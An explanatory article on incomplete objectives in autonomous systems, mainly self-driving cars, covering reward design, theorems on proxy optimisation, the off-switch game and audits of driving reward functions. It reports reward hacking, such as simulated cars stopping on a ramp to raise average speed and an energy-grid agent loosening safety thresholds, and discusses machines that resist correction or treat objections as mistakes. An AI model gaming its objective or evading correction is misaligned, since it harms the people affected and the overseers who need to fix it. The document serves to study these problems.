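# Incomplete objectives in self-driving cars and other autonomous systems, and how missing preferences are found and corrected after deployment

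## Objectives, and the ways in which one can be incomplete

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a delivery robot, a drone, or a program that runs errands on a computer, chooses its own actions while it works. Its builders cannot write down the right action for every situation in advance, so they give it an objective, a statement of what to achieve that lets the system compare outcomes. An objective is incomplete when it omits something people care about in the outcome. For example, a car whose objective covers only arrival times and collisions can meet that objective perfectly and still make its passengers sick.

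Engineers sometimes call the objective they gave a machine a proxy objective, because it stands in for what people want. Differences between the two often become apparent only after the machine is deployed, and somebody then has to notice them, report them and change the software.

### How an objective steers a machine

Anything that people care about in an outcome is an attribute of it: travel time, safety, comfort, obedience to traffic law. For each attribute that goes into the objective, the engineers choose a measure and a weight, the number that sets how much that attribute counts against the others. The score of an outcome is then usually a weighted sum,

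score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the x's are the measurements and the w's are the weights. The machine searches for the behaviour with the highest score. (If every term is a charge, engineers call the sum a cost, and the machine searches for the lowest.) An attribute that nobody put in has, in effect, a weight of zero. The machine will then give up any amount of it for the slightest gain in something that does count, which is where the proofs about incomplete objectives start.

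A planner searches for its next action while the vehicle is on the road. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner called PDM, which won a planning competition in 2023. At each step, PDM assumes that surrounding vehicles will keep their current speed for four seconds. It generates 15 candidate drives with different target speeds, scores each on compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and carries out the one with the best score.

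A learning algorithm does most of its searching beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour. A simulated car drives through an enormous number of trials while the algorithm adjusts a neural network to make the total reward as large as possible. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) gave the car a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint it reached and subtracted up to 0.01 for every time step with an acceleration above 3 metres per second squared. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds a penalty for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. It also rewards the car for keeping near the middle of the lane. Passengers don't particularly care about being in the middle of the lane, but driving there tends to make for good trips. Adding rewards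 for behaviour that the engineers expect to help, rather than for the outcome itself, is called reward shaping.

Adjusting the weights alone can considerably change how a car drives. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one network that received the weights as part of its input, so they could alter its driving without retraining it. They set the collision penalty at 0.2 and the discomfort penalty at zero for an aggressive driver, 3.0 and 0.05 for a normal driver, and 3.0 and 0.1 for a cautious one. The settings also changed some smaller terms and the maximum speed at which the car could reach its goal and still earn the reward. The aggressive driver reached the goal most often, gave the roughest ride and crashed most. The cautious driver reached the goal least often, yet crashed slightly more than the normal one. The researchers attributed the extra crashes to hesitation in dense traffic, which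 can provoke dangerous encounters.

### The standard model, and the car in the garage

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this arrangement the standard model: "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." He traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the ends as given. He also finds it outside artificial intelligence, in fields where control engineers minimise a cost, statisticians minimise a loss, and economists maximise welfare. In each case the objective is fixed and supplied from outside, and the method provides no way to check whether it is the right one.

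The rules of chess include the objective, but driving has no such rule. The fourth edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a car whose objective is to reach its destination safely. Any road carries some risk from other drivers or failing equipment, so "a strict goal of safety requires staying in the garage." For the car to leave the garage, someone must also give weight to progress, and that choice determines how much risk of injury the car will accept to save time, whether or not they think of it that way. Russell and Norvig also ask how far the car may annoy other drivers and how much it should soften its steering and braking to avoid jolting the passenger, questions they consider hard to answer in advance.

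The standard model persists because nearly every algorithm needs some specification of the goal before it can run, even though hardly anyone argues that engineers can write out a complete objective for driving. Russell and Norvig admit that almost all the technical material in their own book assumes such a specification. Their alternative is a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and treats people's behaviour as evidence. They note that a wrong objective is easy to correct in a laboratory, where one can reset the system, fix the objective and try again, but hold that this stops being viable once the machine is out in the world. That is a little too strong for cars, since a manufacturer can send out new software, but the update comes too late for people the mistake has already harmed.

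Asking people what they want also tends to give engineers an incomplete objective. Dorsa Sadigh, who works on human-robot interaction at Stanford University, told Quanta Magazine that anyone on the street would say they want "collision avoidance" from an autonomous car, but that people turn out to have many other preferences. The magazine adds that very safe cars go too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel ill. Sadigh was giving her impression as a researcher, not survey results, and engineers do already know about comfort. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2022) say an automated taxi should deliver a safe, fast, legal and comfortable trip, and profits. But the list doesn't specify how to measure or weigh these goals, and it leaves out the drivers stuck behind the taxi.

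### Two trips across town

Suppose a car can take a passenger across town in two ways. Trip A takes 20 minutes and includes 12 hard brakings. Trip B takes 22 minutes and includes none. An objective that counts only minutes ranks A first, and would still do so if A included 50 hard brakings. If the objective adds a penalty of c minutes for each hard braking, A's total becomes 20 + 12c minutes and B's stays at 22, so B ranks first when c is more than 1/6 of a minute, or ten seconds. With a penalty of 0.3 minutes, for example, the totals are 23.6 minutes for A and 22 for B.

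With only two trips to choose from, the exact penalty for hard braking hardly matters, as long as it exceeds ten seconds. It matters more when there is a third trip, C, which takes 21 minutes and includes 3 hard brakings.

| Charge per hard braking (minutes) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Car takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 21.0 | A |
| 0.1 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 21.3 | A |
| 0.2 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 21.6 | C |
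| 0.3 | 23.6 | 22.0 | 21.9 | C |
| 0.4 | 24.8 | 22.0 | 22.2 | B |

The choice switches from A to C at a charge of 1/9 and from C to B at 1/3. A planner that compares 15 candidates can have many more switching points, and an engineer who sets the charge slightly wrong will put it on the wrong side of some of them.

An engineer can choose the 0.3 by trying a value, watching the car drive and adjusting. Distelzweig and colleagues write that reward functions for driving typically need extensive tuning of this kind. The tuned value is likely to reflect the taste of whoever was watching. One could also ask passengers how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid one hard braking, though few people have ever thought about braking in those terms.

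Engineers could also watch what passengers choose. Russell counts choices, commands, requests, permissions and even inaction as evidence of what people prefer. A passenger who takes B when A is the only alternative reveals a penalty of more than ten seconds, but not how much more. One who takes C out of the three reveals a penalty between 7 and 20 seconds. Both inferences assume that the passenger chose well. Russell gives the example of a machine that takes a losing chess player's moves at face value and concludes that the player wanted to lose. Engineers would make the same mistake if they concluded that a passenger who picked the fast trip without knowing about the braking didn't mind it.

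Even a well-chosen penalty for hard braking has limits. The weighted sum penalizes the twelfth hard braking as much as the first, but a passenger's nausea may not increase by the same amount each time. The penalty also applies when the car brakes hard to save a pedestrian, so it has to be much smaller than the penalty for a collision. Passengers differ too, so using the same penalty for all of them will be wrong for some.

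### Four faults that look alike

Suppose that a car keeps taking trip A, with B as the only alternative, and riders complain. They can't tell from the ride why the car chooses A. The engineers may have left braking out of the objective, or given it a weight of 0.1, which is too low to change the choice. They may have given it a weight of 0.3 and still got trip A, because the car's traffic forecast predicted 2 hard brakings on that route instead of 12 (which makes the cost 20.6), or because the planner never generated trip B. Or the passengers may have sincerely told the engineers that only time mattered, then changed their minds after several hard brakings.

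Russell and Norvig (1995) write in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the first edition of their textbook, that the rational action depends on the performance measure, what the machine has perceived so far, what it knows about its surroundings, and the actions open to it. Only the performance measure, the standard by which an outside observer judges success, concerns the objective. A shortcoming in any of the other three can produce the same behaviour as an incomplete objective, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the objective is at fault.

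When an attribute is missing, engineers have to find something to measure, choose a weight for it and retrain or reconfigure the machine. Adjusting the existing weights will not reliably make up for the missing attribute. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a driving policy on a reward that covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In the harder of their two sets of traffic scenes, among cars that followed a simple rule-based model, it reached its goal in 80% of drives, compared with 25% for PDM, whose scoring includes comfort. On comfort it scored about 28 out of 100, compared with about 91 for PDM. The two differ in many other ways, so the missing comfort term may not explain the whole gap, but the researchers concluded that the simple reward was insufficient for comfortable driving.

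A measure that looks right can also leave out an attribute. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained networks to control a car joining a simulated highway, and rewarded them for high average traffic speed instead of a short average commute. Smaller networks merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down for it. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

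If the objective includes an attribute but gives it the wrong weight, engineers can change the weight without measuring anything new. Doing so usually makes something else worse. In *CounterPlay* (2026), another study of simulated driving, a search for ways out of failures led to fewer at-fault collisions when it used only a cautious driving profile than when it used only an aggressive one, but also to fewer completed drives. Wrong weights may still be the milder problem. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty reward functions for traffic and three other tasks. Performance by the true standard dropped with one of the four that had the right attributes but the wrong weights, and with four of the five that used a wrong or too narrow measure. Nine cases, all designed by the researchers, are too few to establish a general rule.

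Neither repair helps when the objective is right but the machine perceives or plans badly. By design, none of PDM's 15 candidates changes lanes, so no weight on progress can make it do so. Distelzweig and colleagues kept PDM's scoring but added a learned driving model that proposed eight more candidates whenever all 15 scored zero. In the same hard scenes, the share of drives that reached the goal rose from 25% to 67%, while the comfort score fell from 91 to 46.

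The learned driver also has a fault of this kind. Its objective penalized collisions from the start. It caused a collision in 0.5% of drives among copies of itself, as in training, but in 21% of drives among replayed recordings of human traffic. Some of that gap may arise because recorded cars cannot swerve. But the driver also did much worse among other simulated cars that could react than among its copies. A version with a collision penalty six times as large, among other changes, showed an even wider gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic.

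One of Sadigh's examples could be a fault in either the objective or perception. Driving in San Francisco, she has often got stuck behind a self-driving car that had stalled in the street over something like a plastic bag in the wind. Quanta Magazine presents this as a case of an incomplete list of goals, since the car avoids moving objects as its programmers told it to. But if the software mistook the bag for something solid, the objective may have been fine and perception needs fixing. An engineer could check by replaying the scene with the bag labeled correctly. If the car drives on, perception was at fault, but if it still waits, the objective probably gives too little weight, or none, to the people behind.

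An unstated preference may be one that people held but did not mention, or one that they formed only after experiencing the system's behaviour. A better interview can bring out the first kind, but neither an interview nor a replay can reveal a preference that did not yet exist. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people cannot necessarily articulate their values and needs. In his 2022 essay, he adds that preferences seem to change with experience, and asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035. For a car, the practical answer is to let people ride, keep asking them about their preferences afterwards, and leave the objective open to change. Passengers may also get used to the braking, in which case the complaints stop without any repair. Russell worries about a more deliberate version of this, in which a machine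 gradually changes people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

In the United States, a manufacturer can repair cars already on the road through a software recall, a defect notice filed with the road-safety regulator NHTSA whose remedy is a software update. Until the update is ready, the company or an authority can impose an operating restriction, a limit on where or when the system may run. A restriction partly works whichever fault causes the behaviour, because it keeps the car out of situations where the behaviour occurs, but an update works only if the engineers have identified the right fault.

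## What theory says about optimising an incomplete objective

A machine with an incomplete objective can still help its designer a great deal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising such an objective must eventually leave the designer worse off. The proofs assume a simplified world, so their implications for a car depend on which of the assumptions it meets.

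### The model and its two theorems

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the designer cares about. The designer's utility, U, is how good the state really is for the designer, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A second function, C, represents limited resources such as time, money or road space. C also rises with every attribute, and only states where C is at or below zero are possible. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

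The designer cannot spell out all L attributes, so the machine gets a proxy objective that covers only J of them. It then changes the world bit by bit, moving only through possible states, until the proxy score approaches its highest possible value or grows without limit. These are the only assumptions about how the machine searches, so the results hold for any algorithm that meets them.

According to Theorem 1, if a machine settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its floor. Suppose the objective includes speed but not comfort, and the machine has settled with comfort above its floor. It could lower comfort slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise speed. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so the machine cannot have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that ending at the floor may not be a bad outcome. If the floor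 is tolerable, the gain in speed could be worth the lost comfort.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which a machine optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below a given level, however low. The first is that the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set, one that includes its own edges and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition is that at least one of the attributes the proxy leaves out has a low enough minimum value.

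The proof starts from the acceptable states, which are the possible states at or above the chosen level. These form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the machine can score higher by cutting an unmentioned attribute and raising a mentioned one, as long as the unmentioned attribute is above its floor. A machine that approaches the highest possible proxy score will therefore exceed the highest score of any acceptable state, and every state that scores above that is unacceptable.

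Compactness is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose there are only two attributes, x and y, utility is x + y, and the constraint is that x + y cannot exceed 10. A machine given only x as its objective can raise x forever while lowering y by the same amount, so utility stays at 10. Few real trade-offs work like this, because the first minute saved on a trip may barely reduce the passenger's comfort, while the tenth requires violent driving. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some technical assumptions, the compactness condition holds when the utility each attribute yields for the resources it uses keeps shrinking towards zero.

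### A rise followed by a fall

The paper's own example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the proxy objective includes only revenue and engagement. The system starts with a ranking that is good for diversity and well-being.

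The table shows one such system raising revenue and engagement equally. The starting values, the minimums of zero and the path are illustrative and do not come from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
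| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For more than half of the climb in proxy score, the total rises too, as the designer hoped. The total peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Most of the fall comes at the very end, between the sixth row and the last, where the total loses 3.4 while the proxy score gains less than 0.6. An engineer who watched only the proxy score would see it rise steadily from 4 to 14.1, with nothing unusual at 10, where the total peaks.

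Adding attributes to the proxy helps. If the system fully optimises the sum of J of the four attributes, the total of all four ends at 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. A proxy that omits just one attribute therefore still ends slightly below the starting total of 17.6.

Whether optimising the proxy helps or harms also depends on the starting point. If all four attributes had started at 1, for a total of 4, optimising the two-attribute proxy would still have brought the total to 14.1, a large improvement. Because the floors are at zero, the total can't end below 14.1 on this path. The example therefore shows the total rising and then falling, but not the unlimited loss of Theorem 2. Showing that loss would require much lower floors and a different constraint, because a sum of squares also counts negative values, so cutting an attribute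 below zero would free no room for the others.

### How much a car can trade away

A car meets some of these assumptions better than others. Time and comfort do compete. A car that stops from 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes 3.5 seconds longer than if it had covered the same distance without slowing. At 8 metres per second squared, roughly the limit for tyres on a dry road, the delay is 0.9 seconds. A car that optimises only for time therefore saves 2.6 seconds per stop by braking as hard as its tyres allow, and comfort falls to its minimum, as in Theorem 1. But physics sets that minimum, so the passengers' discomfort is severe but bounded.

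Other attributes, most obviously a pedestrian's safety, have much lower floors. Engineers do include collisions in the objective. The dangerous omissions are attributes that can get much worse and that nobody thought to include, such as the delay to a fire engine stuck behind the car.

Also, not all attributes compete. Slowing down early for a red light is more comfortable than stopping late and uses less energy, so an objective that rewarded saving energy would protect some comfort even if it left comfort out. Theorem 1 relies on every cut in a missing attribute freeing something the machine can use to raise its score.

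The machine in the model also gets as close as possible to the best proxy score, while a planner that chooses among 15 candidate drives can only take the best of the 15. A weak search limits how far the car can push a missing attribute towards its floor. In Pan and colleagues' highway experiment, it was the larger networks that found the trick of parking on the ramp. Better planning could therefore make a given omission more harmful, even if the objective stays the same. Limits on one car also don't limit the total loss very much, because every car in a fleet can run the same software and repeat the same small loss on each trip.

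Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an incomplete objective is not necessarily unsafe. In their view, safety depends on whether the behaviour that scores best on the written objective is acceptable by the intended standard. Two objectives can give different scores and still lead to the same choices. For example, if one score is always twice the other plus five, both objectives rank every option identically.

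They also bound the loss when the two scores disagree. Suppose both use the same scale, and the written score is never wrong by more than ε for any behaviour open to the machine. Then choosing by the written score loses at most 2ε, because that score can overrate the behaviour the machine picks by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε.

The trips across town show how the bound works. Suppose each hard braking is as bad for the passenger as 0.3 extra minutes of travel, and the car counts only time. The car's score is off by 3.6 minutes for trip A, 0 for B and 0.9 for C, so the loss can't exceed 7.2 minutes. The actual loss is 1.7 minutes, because the car chooses A, which is equivalent to 23.6 minutes for the passenger, when C is equivalent to 21.9. If A had 50 hard brakings, its error would be 15 minutes and the loss would be 13.1 minutes.

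This reply is compatible with Theorem 2, where low floors prevent any such bound from holding. In practice, ε is hard to know. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an error can look small on the examples engineers have tested but be much larger for the behaviours that optimisation finds. The bound also offers no protection if the standard for judging the loss leaves out a critical constraint or understates severe harm.

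### Holding the rest still, or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first limits the machine's impact by requiring it to keep every attribute the proxy omits unchanged. If the proxy scores the included attributes as the designer would with the others fixed, any gain in the proxy score is then an equal gain for the designer.

This rule is safe but may achieve very little. At the start of the table, holding diversity and well-being at 6.78 leaves just enough resource to keep revenue and engagement at 2, so the system can't improve anything. The rule is also hard to implement, because the machine has to avoid disturbing many attributes that nobody has specified. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably. The problem is worse for a car, because driving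 anywhere uses road space that other people could have used.

The second remedy is to update the objective. At regular intervals, the designer reviews what has happened and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off. Updating alone isn't enough, because a sufficiently destructive machine could wreck an unmentioned attribute before the first review for a tiny gain in its score. With the worst possible machine, the designer can do no better than switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

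The analysis therefore assumes an efficient machine, one that reduces an unmentioned attribute only when this allows gains in the mentioned ones. The designer chooses which attributes to mention by their sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from raising it slightly, divided by the extra resource this takes. If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes and values them correctly, every increase in the proxy score near the current state also increases utility. The designer can repeat this step, choosing new attributes as sensitivities change. Improvement is guaranteed until the top J + 1 attributes are equally sensitive, as long as the machine doesn't move too far between reviews.

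In the example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement start at 0.25 each, and diversity and well-being at about 0.07, so the original proxy was right at first. When all four values reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and the designer should stop the system. If revenue and engagement rise by one unit between reviews, the designer has three reviews to notice this. If they rise by five units, they are already at 7 by the first review, and the total is 16, lower than at the start. The designer could then recover the loss with a proxy that names diversity and well-being. A new proxy can't undo a passenger's injury, so the length of the interval between reviews matters more for a car.

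Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two approaches leads to the best possible state. At each review, the designer names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds all the others constant. Starting from the top of the table, the designer could first name revenue and diversity, which would bring both to 5 and raise the total to 18.8. Naming engagement and well-being next would raise it to 20. But the machine must be able to hold unmentioned attributes constant and the designer must be able to keep revising the objective, each of which is difficult on its own.

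In the model, the designer can't convey every attribute at once but knows which ones matter most at a given moment, including those the objective leaves out. For cars, this may be the hardest condition to meet, because a company that has never heard of a rider's objection to hard braking can't judge how much it matters.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable machine before it could safely pursue a fixed objective. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes, not ones that judge actions directly, for instance by how closely the actions imitate a person's.

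They define catastrophe by comparing two poor ways of choosing behaviour. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot that skilfully pursues a random objective might rearrange the world into something nobody can live in. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between those two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic. Their main result is a lower bound on the information that the proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences:

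bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable machine could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what the machine would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary objective. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily two probability distributions can be told apart. The formula divides by p because even a perfectly described safe outcome is of no use if the machine can't reach it. The designer therefore needs something like a list of alternatives, and the list has to be longer when the machine is less likely to be able to reach any given one.

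How demanding this is depends on the values assumed. True rewards in the model lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001 (including an allowance for variation), and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, smaller than many photographs.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a software-writing agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take much less information than describing one in full, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Whether the bound is prohibitive therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

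The theorem also assumes that learning how much people like one outcome reveals nothing about how much they like any other. Human preferences about driving don't fit this assumption, since someone who hates 12 hard brakings will also hate 13. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of outcomes that people value equally. They argue that the bound could remain just as high, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. That seems doubtful for a car. Traffic may rule out one smooth trip, specified by the car's exact position at each second, but leave another possible, so achieving some smooth trip can be far easier than achieving any particular one. The proof may apply better to an agent with free control of an energy grid, one of their examples, than to a car.

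They also find that a less capable machine can do better. Their Goldilocks' Law concerns a machine that tries to raise its proxy score but is penalised for straying from harmless default behaviour. However few bits the designer conveys, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give better results than the default alone, provided that some default behaviours are better than others. In practice, engineers can penalise departures from an earlier version of a system or stop training early. The table shows the same pattern, since a system that stopped at 5 would have done well.

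The law guarantees that a good stopping point exists, but developers may not be able to find it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that they cannot locate in advance the point at which more optimisation becomes harmful, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The paper's argument relies on the danger that an AI system resists correction and the loss of control becomes irreversible. A car company can often learn from complaints that it has optimised too far and then reverse the change, so it doesn't need to know the point in advance for most attributes of a ride, though it does for harms it cannot undo.

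Marklund and colleagues concede that most known examples of machines exploiting a faulty objective are benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective once they have seen the failure. They worry that there may be too many possible failures to rule out beforehand. In the energy-grid example, the utility company rewards its software agent for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. The company could prohibit this once it found out, but a major blackout may have happened by then.

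A second paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), separates harm from catastrophe more explicitly. A result is detrimental if people would have been better off without the machine, as when a robot knocks over a vase. How catastrophic it is depends on how far its value falls from that of the world without the machine towards that of a world unrelated to human preferences. By this standard, a car that makes its passengers sick is at most slightly detrimental, and so are most of the failures that an incomplete driving objective is likely to cause. These failures still matter, but the strongest theorems are about catastrophic outcomes.

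The information bound also applies only to an objective that stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues expect a machine to do better if it keeps updating its proxy from the designer's feedback, from questions it asks and from what it observes. They leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result partly answers that question, for machines that are efficient and slow enough.

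### What fills the gaps in a contract

People have long had to give each other incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's objective to an employment or supply contract. In economic theory, the ideal contract is complete, meaning that it specifies the reward for every action in every possible situation. Economists and legal scholars consider such contracts usually impossible to write.

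One example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably didn't intend to require delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. They may not have thought of these cases. They may also have thought of some and decided that the drafting wasn't worth the trouble, or left out a condition because a court couldn't verify it.

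Each of these reasons has a counterpart in machine design. Engineers overlook situations, or decide that covering another one costs too much. Some things that matter cannot be built into a reward with current techniques, much as some contract terms cannot be enforced. For example, a company might know that passengers value feeling safe but have no signal from the car that measures it.

Parties to a contract may also leave gaps deliberately. If they expect to learn more later, they may prefer to sign now and renegotiate, or let a court settle what they didn't foresee. The equivalent for a machine is to release it with a provisional objective and revise the objective later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that designers must weigh the risks of releasing a misaligned system against what they could learn by waiting. A car company makes that choice with every release, and the risk also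 falls on other road users, who never agreed to it.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms, and people who break those terms can face penalties in court, social disapproval or the loss of a valuable relationship. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to get to the airport as fast as possible doesn't have to tell the driver not to drive on the pavement or make anyone sick. The driver knows what passengers normally mean, has probably felt carsick, and may want a tip.

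A machine with a written reward function has only the equivalent of a contract's text, without the norms people use to interpret it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on machines that could reproduce how people connect an instruction to the norms around it, but the method has not yet been demonstrated. It would also leave some gaps, because norms are most useful in situations similar to ones many people have already faced, and there was no custom for how a car with nobody inside should behave until such cars existed.

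Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a machine, like an employee under a contract, can have a conflict of interest with the people it works for, even though its only objective is the one its designers gave it. The conflict arises as soon as the written objective differs from what people want. A machine that optimises the written objective may then score well by taking actions that reduce what people value. It may also score better by avoiding renegotiation, so updating the objective depends on the machine not preventing the update.

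### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues examined when a machine has a reason to let people stop it. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the same situation as a game of incomplete information, in which chance sets the action's value and only the human knows it.

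Quanta Magazine illustrates the game with a robot, Robbie, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If every value in the range is equally likely, the three choices compare as follows:

- Booking at once is worth +10 on average.
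- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Asking first is worth +18. There is a 60% chance that the value is positive, in which case it averages +30 and Harriet agrees. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. So the average is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Asking is 8 points better than booking, which is the harm that Harriet's refusals prevent (a 40% chance of a loss that averages 20). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The advantage tends to grow with the robot's uncertainty. If Robbie's estimate ran from −5 to +25, still with an average of +10, asking would add only 0.4 points.

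Quanta Magazine reports that Robbie will defer unless it is completely certain of what Harriet would do. This holds only if Harriet's answers are reliable enough, since people sometimes choose wrongly. If she gives the wrong answer with probability q, whatever the stakes, asking her is worth 18 − 26q. At an error rate of 20%, asking is worth 12.8, which is still better than booking at once. Above about 31%, Robbie serves her better by not asking.

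The paper uses a milder model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If Harriet chooses wrongly 27% of the time when the booking would gain or lose her 10 points, and 12% of the time when it would gain or lose her 20, asking her still yields about 16.5 points. The value of asking therefore depends on what kind of mistakes she makes as well as how often she makes them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the limit of deferring to people with an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has a fairly clear idea of what it should do and the toddler is in no position to judge. Adult passengers can also be poorly placed to judge, for example if the car asks them about hard braking before they have experienced it.

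The game also assumes that asking takes no time or effort. A car can ask about routes and driving style, but it has no time to ask for permission to brake when a child runs into the road. And the game counts only Harriet's preferences, whereas a passenger may approve an aggressive lane change that forces another driver to brake.

The argument also fails if the robot is wrongly certain. Suppose the value of the booking varies between −40 and +60, but Robbie is sure that it's exactly +10. If Harriet never made mistakes, Robbie would expect +10 whether it asked or booked, and would have no reason to prefer either. But if Robbie allows for even a 1% chance that she'll refuse by mistake, it expects only +9.9 from asking, so it books without asking. Harriet gets +10 on average, when she would have got nearly +18 if Robbie had asked. She can't correct Robbie by objecting, because it treats any objection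 as a mistake.

If a car optimises a fixed objective that gives hard braking zero weight, it treats braking as certain not to matter and ranks trips the same way however passengers react. Inverse reward design is one attempt to add uncertainty about the objective, by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designers meant. But a car that is uncertain only about how to weigh time against collisions, and certain that nothing else matters, still has no reason to ask about braking.

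## What audits of written driving objectives have found

Researchers who train simulated cars usually publish at least part of their reward functions, so others can check what the functions leave out. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this for 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included all 13 papers they found in leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus six from respected venues that focus on driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study and wrote to the authors for missing details.

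They looked for eight kinds of problem. Any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while the other four are warnings.

| Check | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Does the reward rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
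| Indifference point | How often could a car crash and still score as well as a parked one? | None of 9 was as strict as the record of a drunk 16–17-year-old |
| Learnable loophole | Does the reward pay for bad habits seen in trained cars? | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Missing attribute | Does the reward ignore something people care about? | No count |
| Redundant attribute | Does the reward count the same thing twice, such as crash damage and repair costs? | No count |
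| Trial-and-error design | Did the designers adjust the reward until the car drove well? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the task? | 9 of the 10 papers studied closely did |

All 19 functions come from research projects. Knox and colleagues could score nine of them, including one for a racing video game, where crashes hurt nobody. Of the other eight, six gave a crash a higher score than staying parked.

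### Rewards for a way of driving

Cars received shaping rewards for keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or staying far from other vehicles, which usually go with good driving. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from someone who is driving erratically. One reward function for highway driving added 0.5 for each vehicle overtaken and subtracted 0.25 for each lane change and 10 for a crash. If each overtaking takes one lane change, 40 overtakings offset the penalty for a crash.

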